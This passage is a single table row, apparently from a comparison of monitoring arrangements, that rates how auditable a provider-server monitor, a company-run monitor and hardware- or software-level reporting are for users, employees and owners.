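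| Auditability | Holds: the monitor runs on the provider's servers, where users can't inspect it | Holds in part: the company can check everything, but its employees and customers can't | Holds in part: owners can examine software, but not easily a chip or what others do with its reports |
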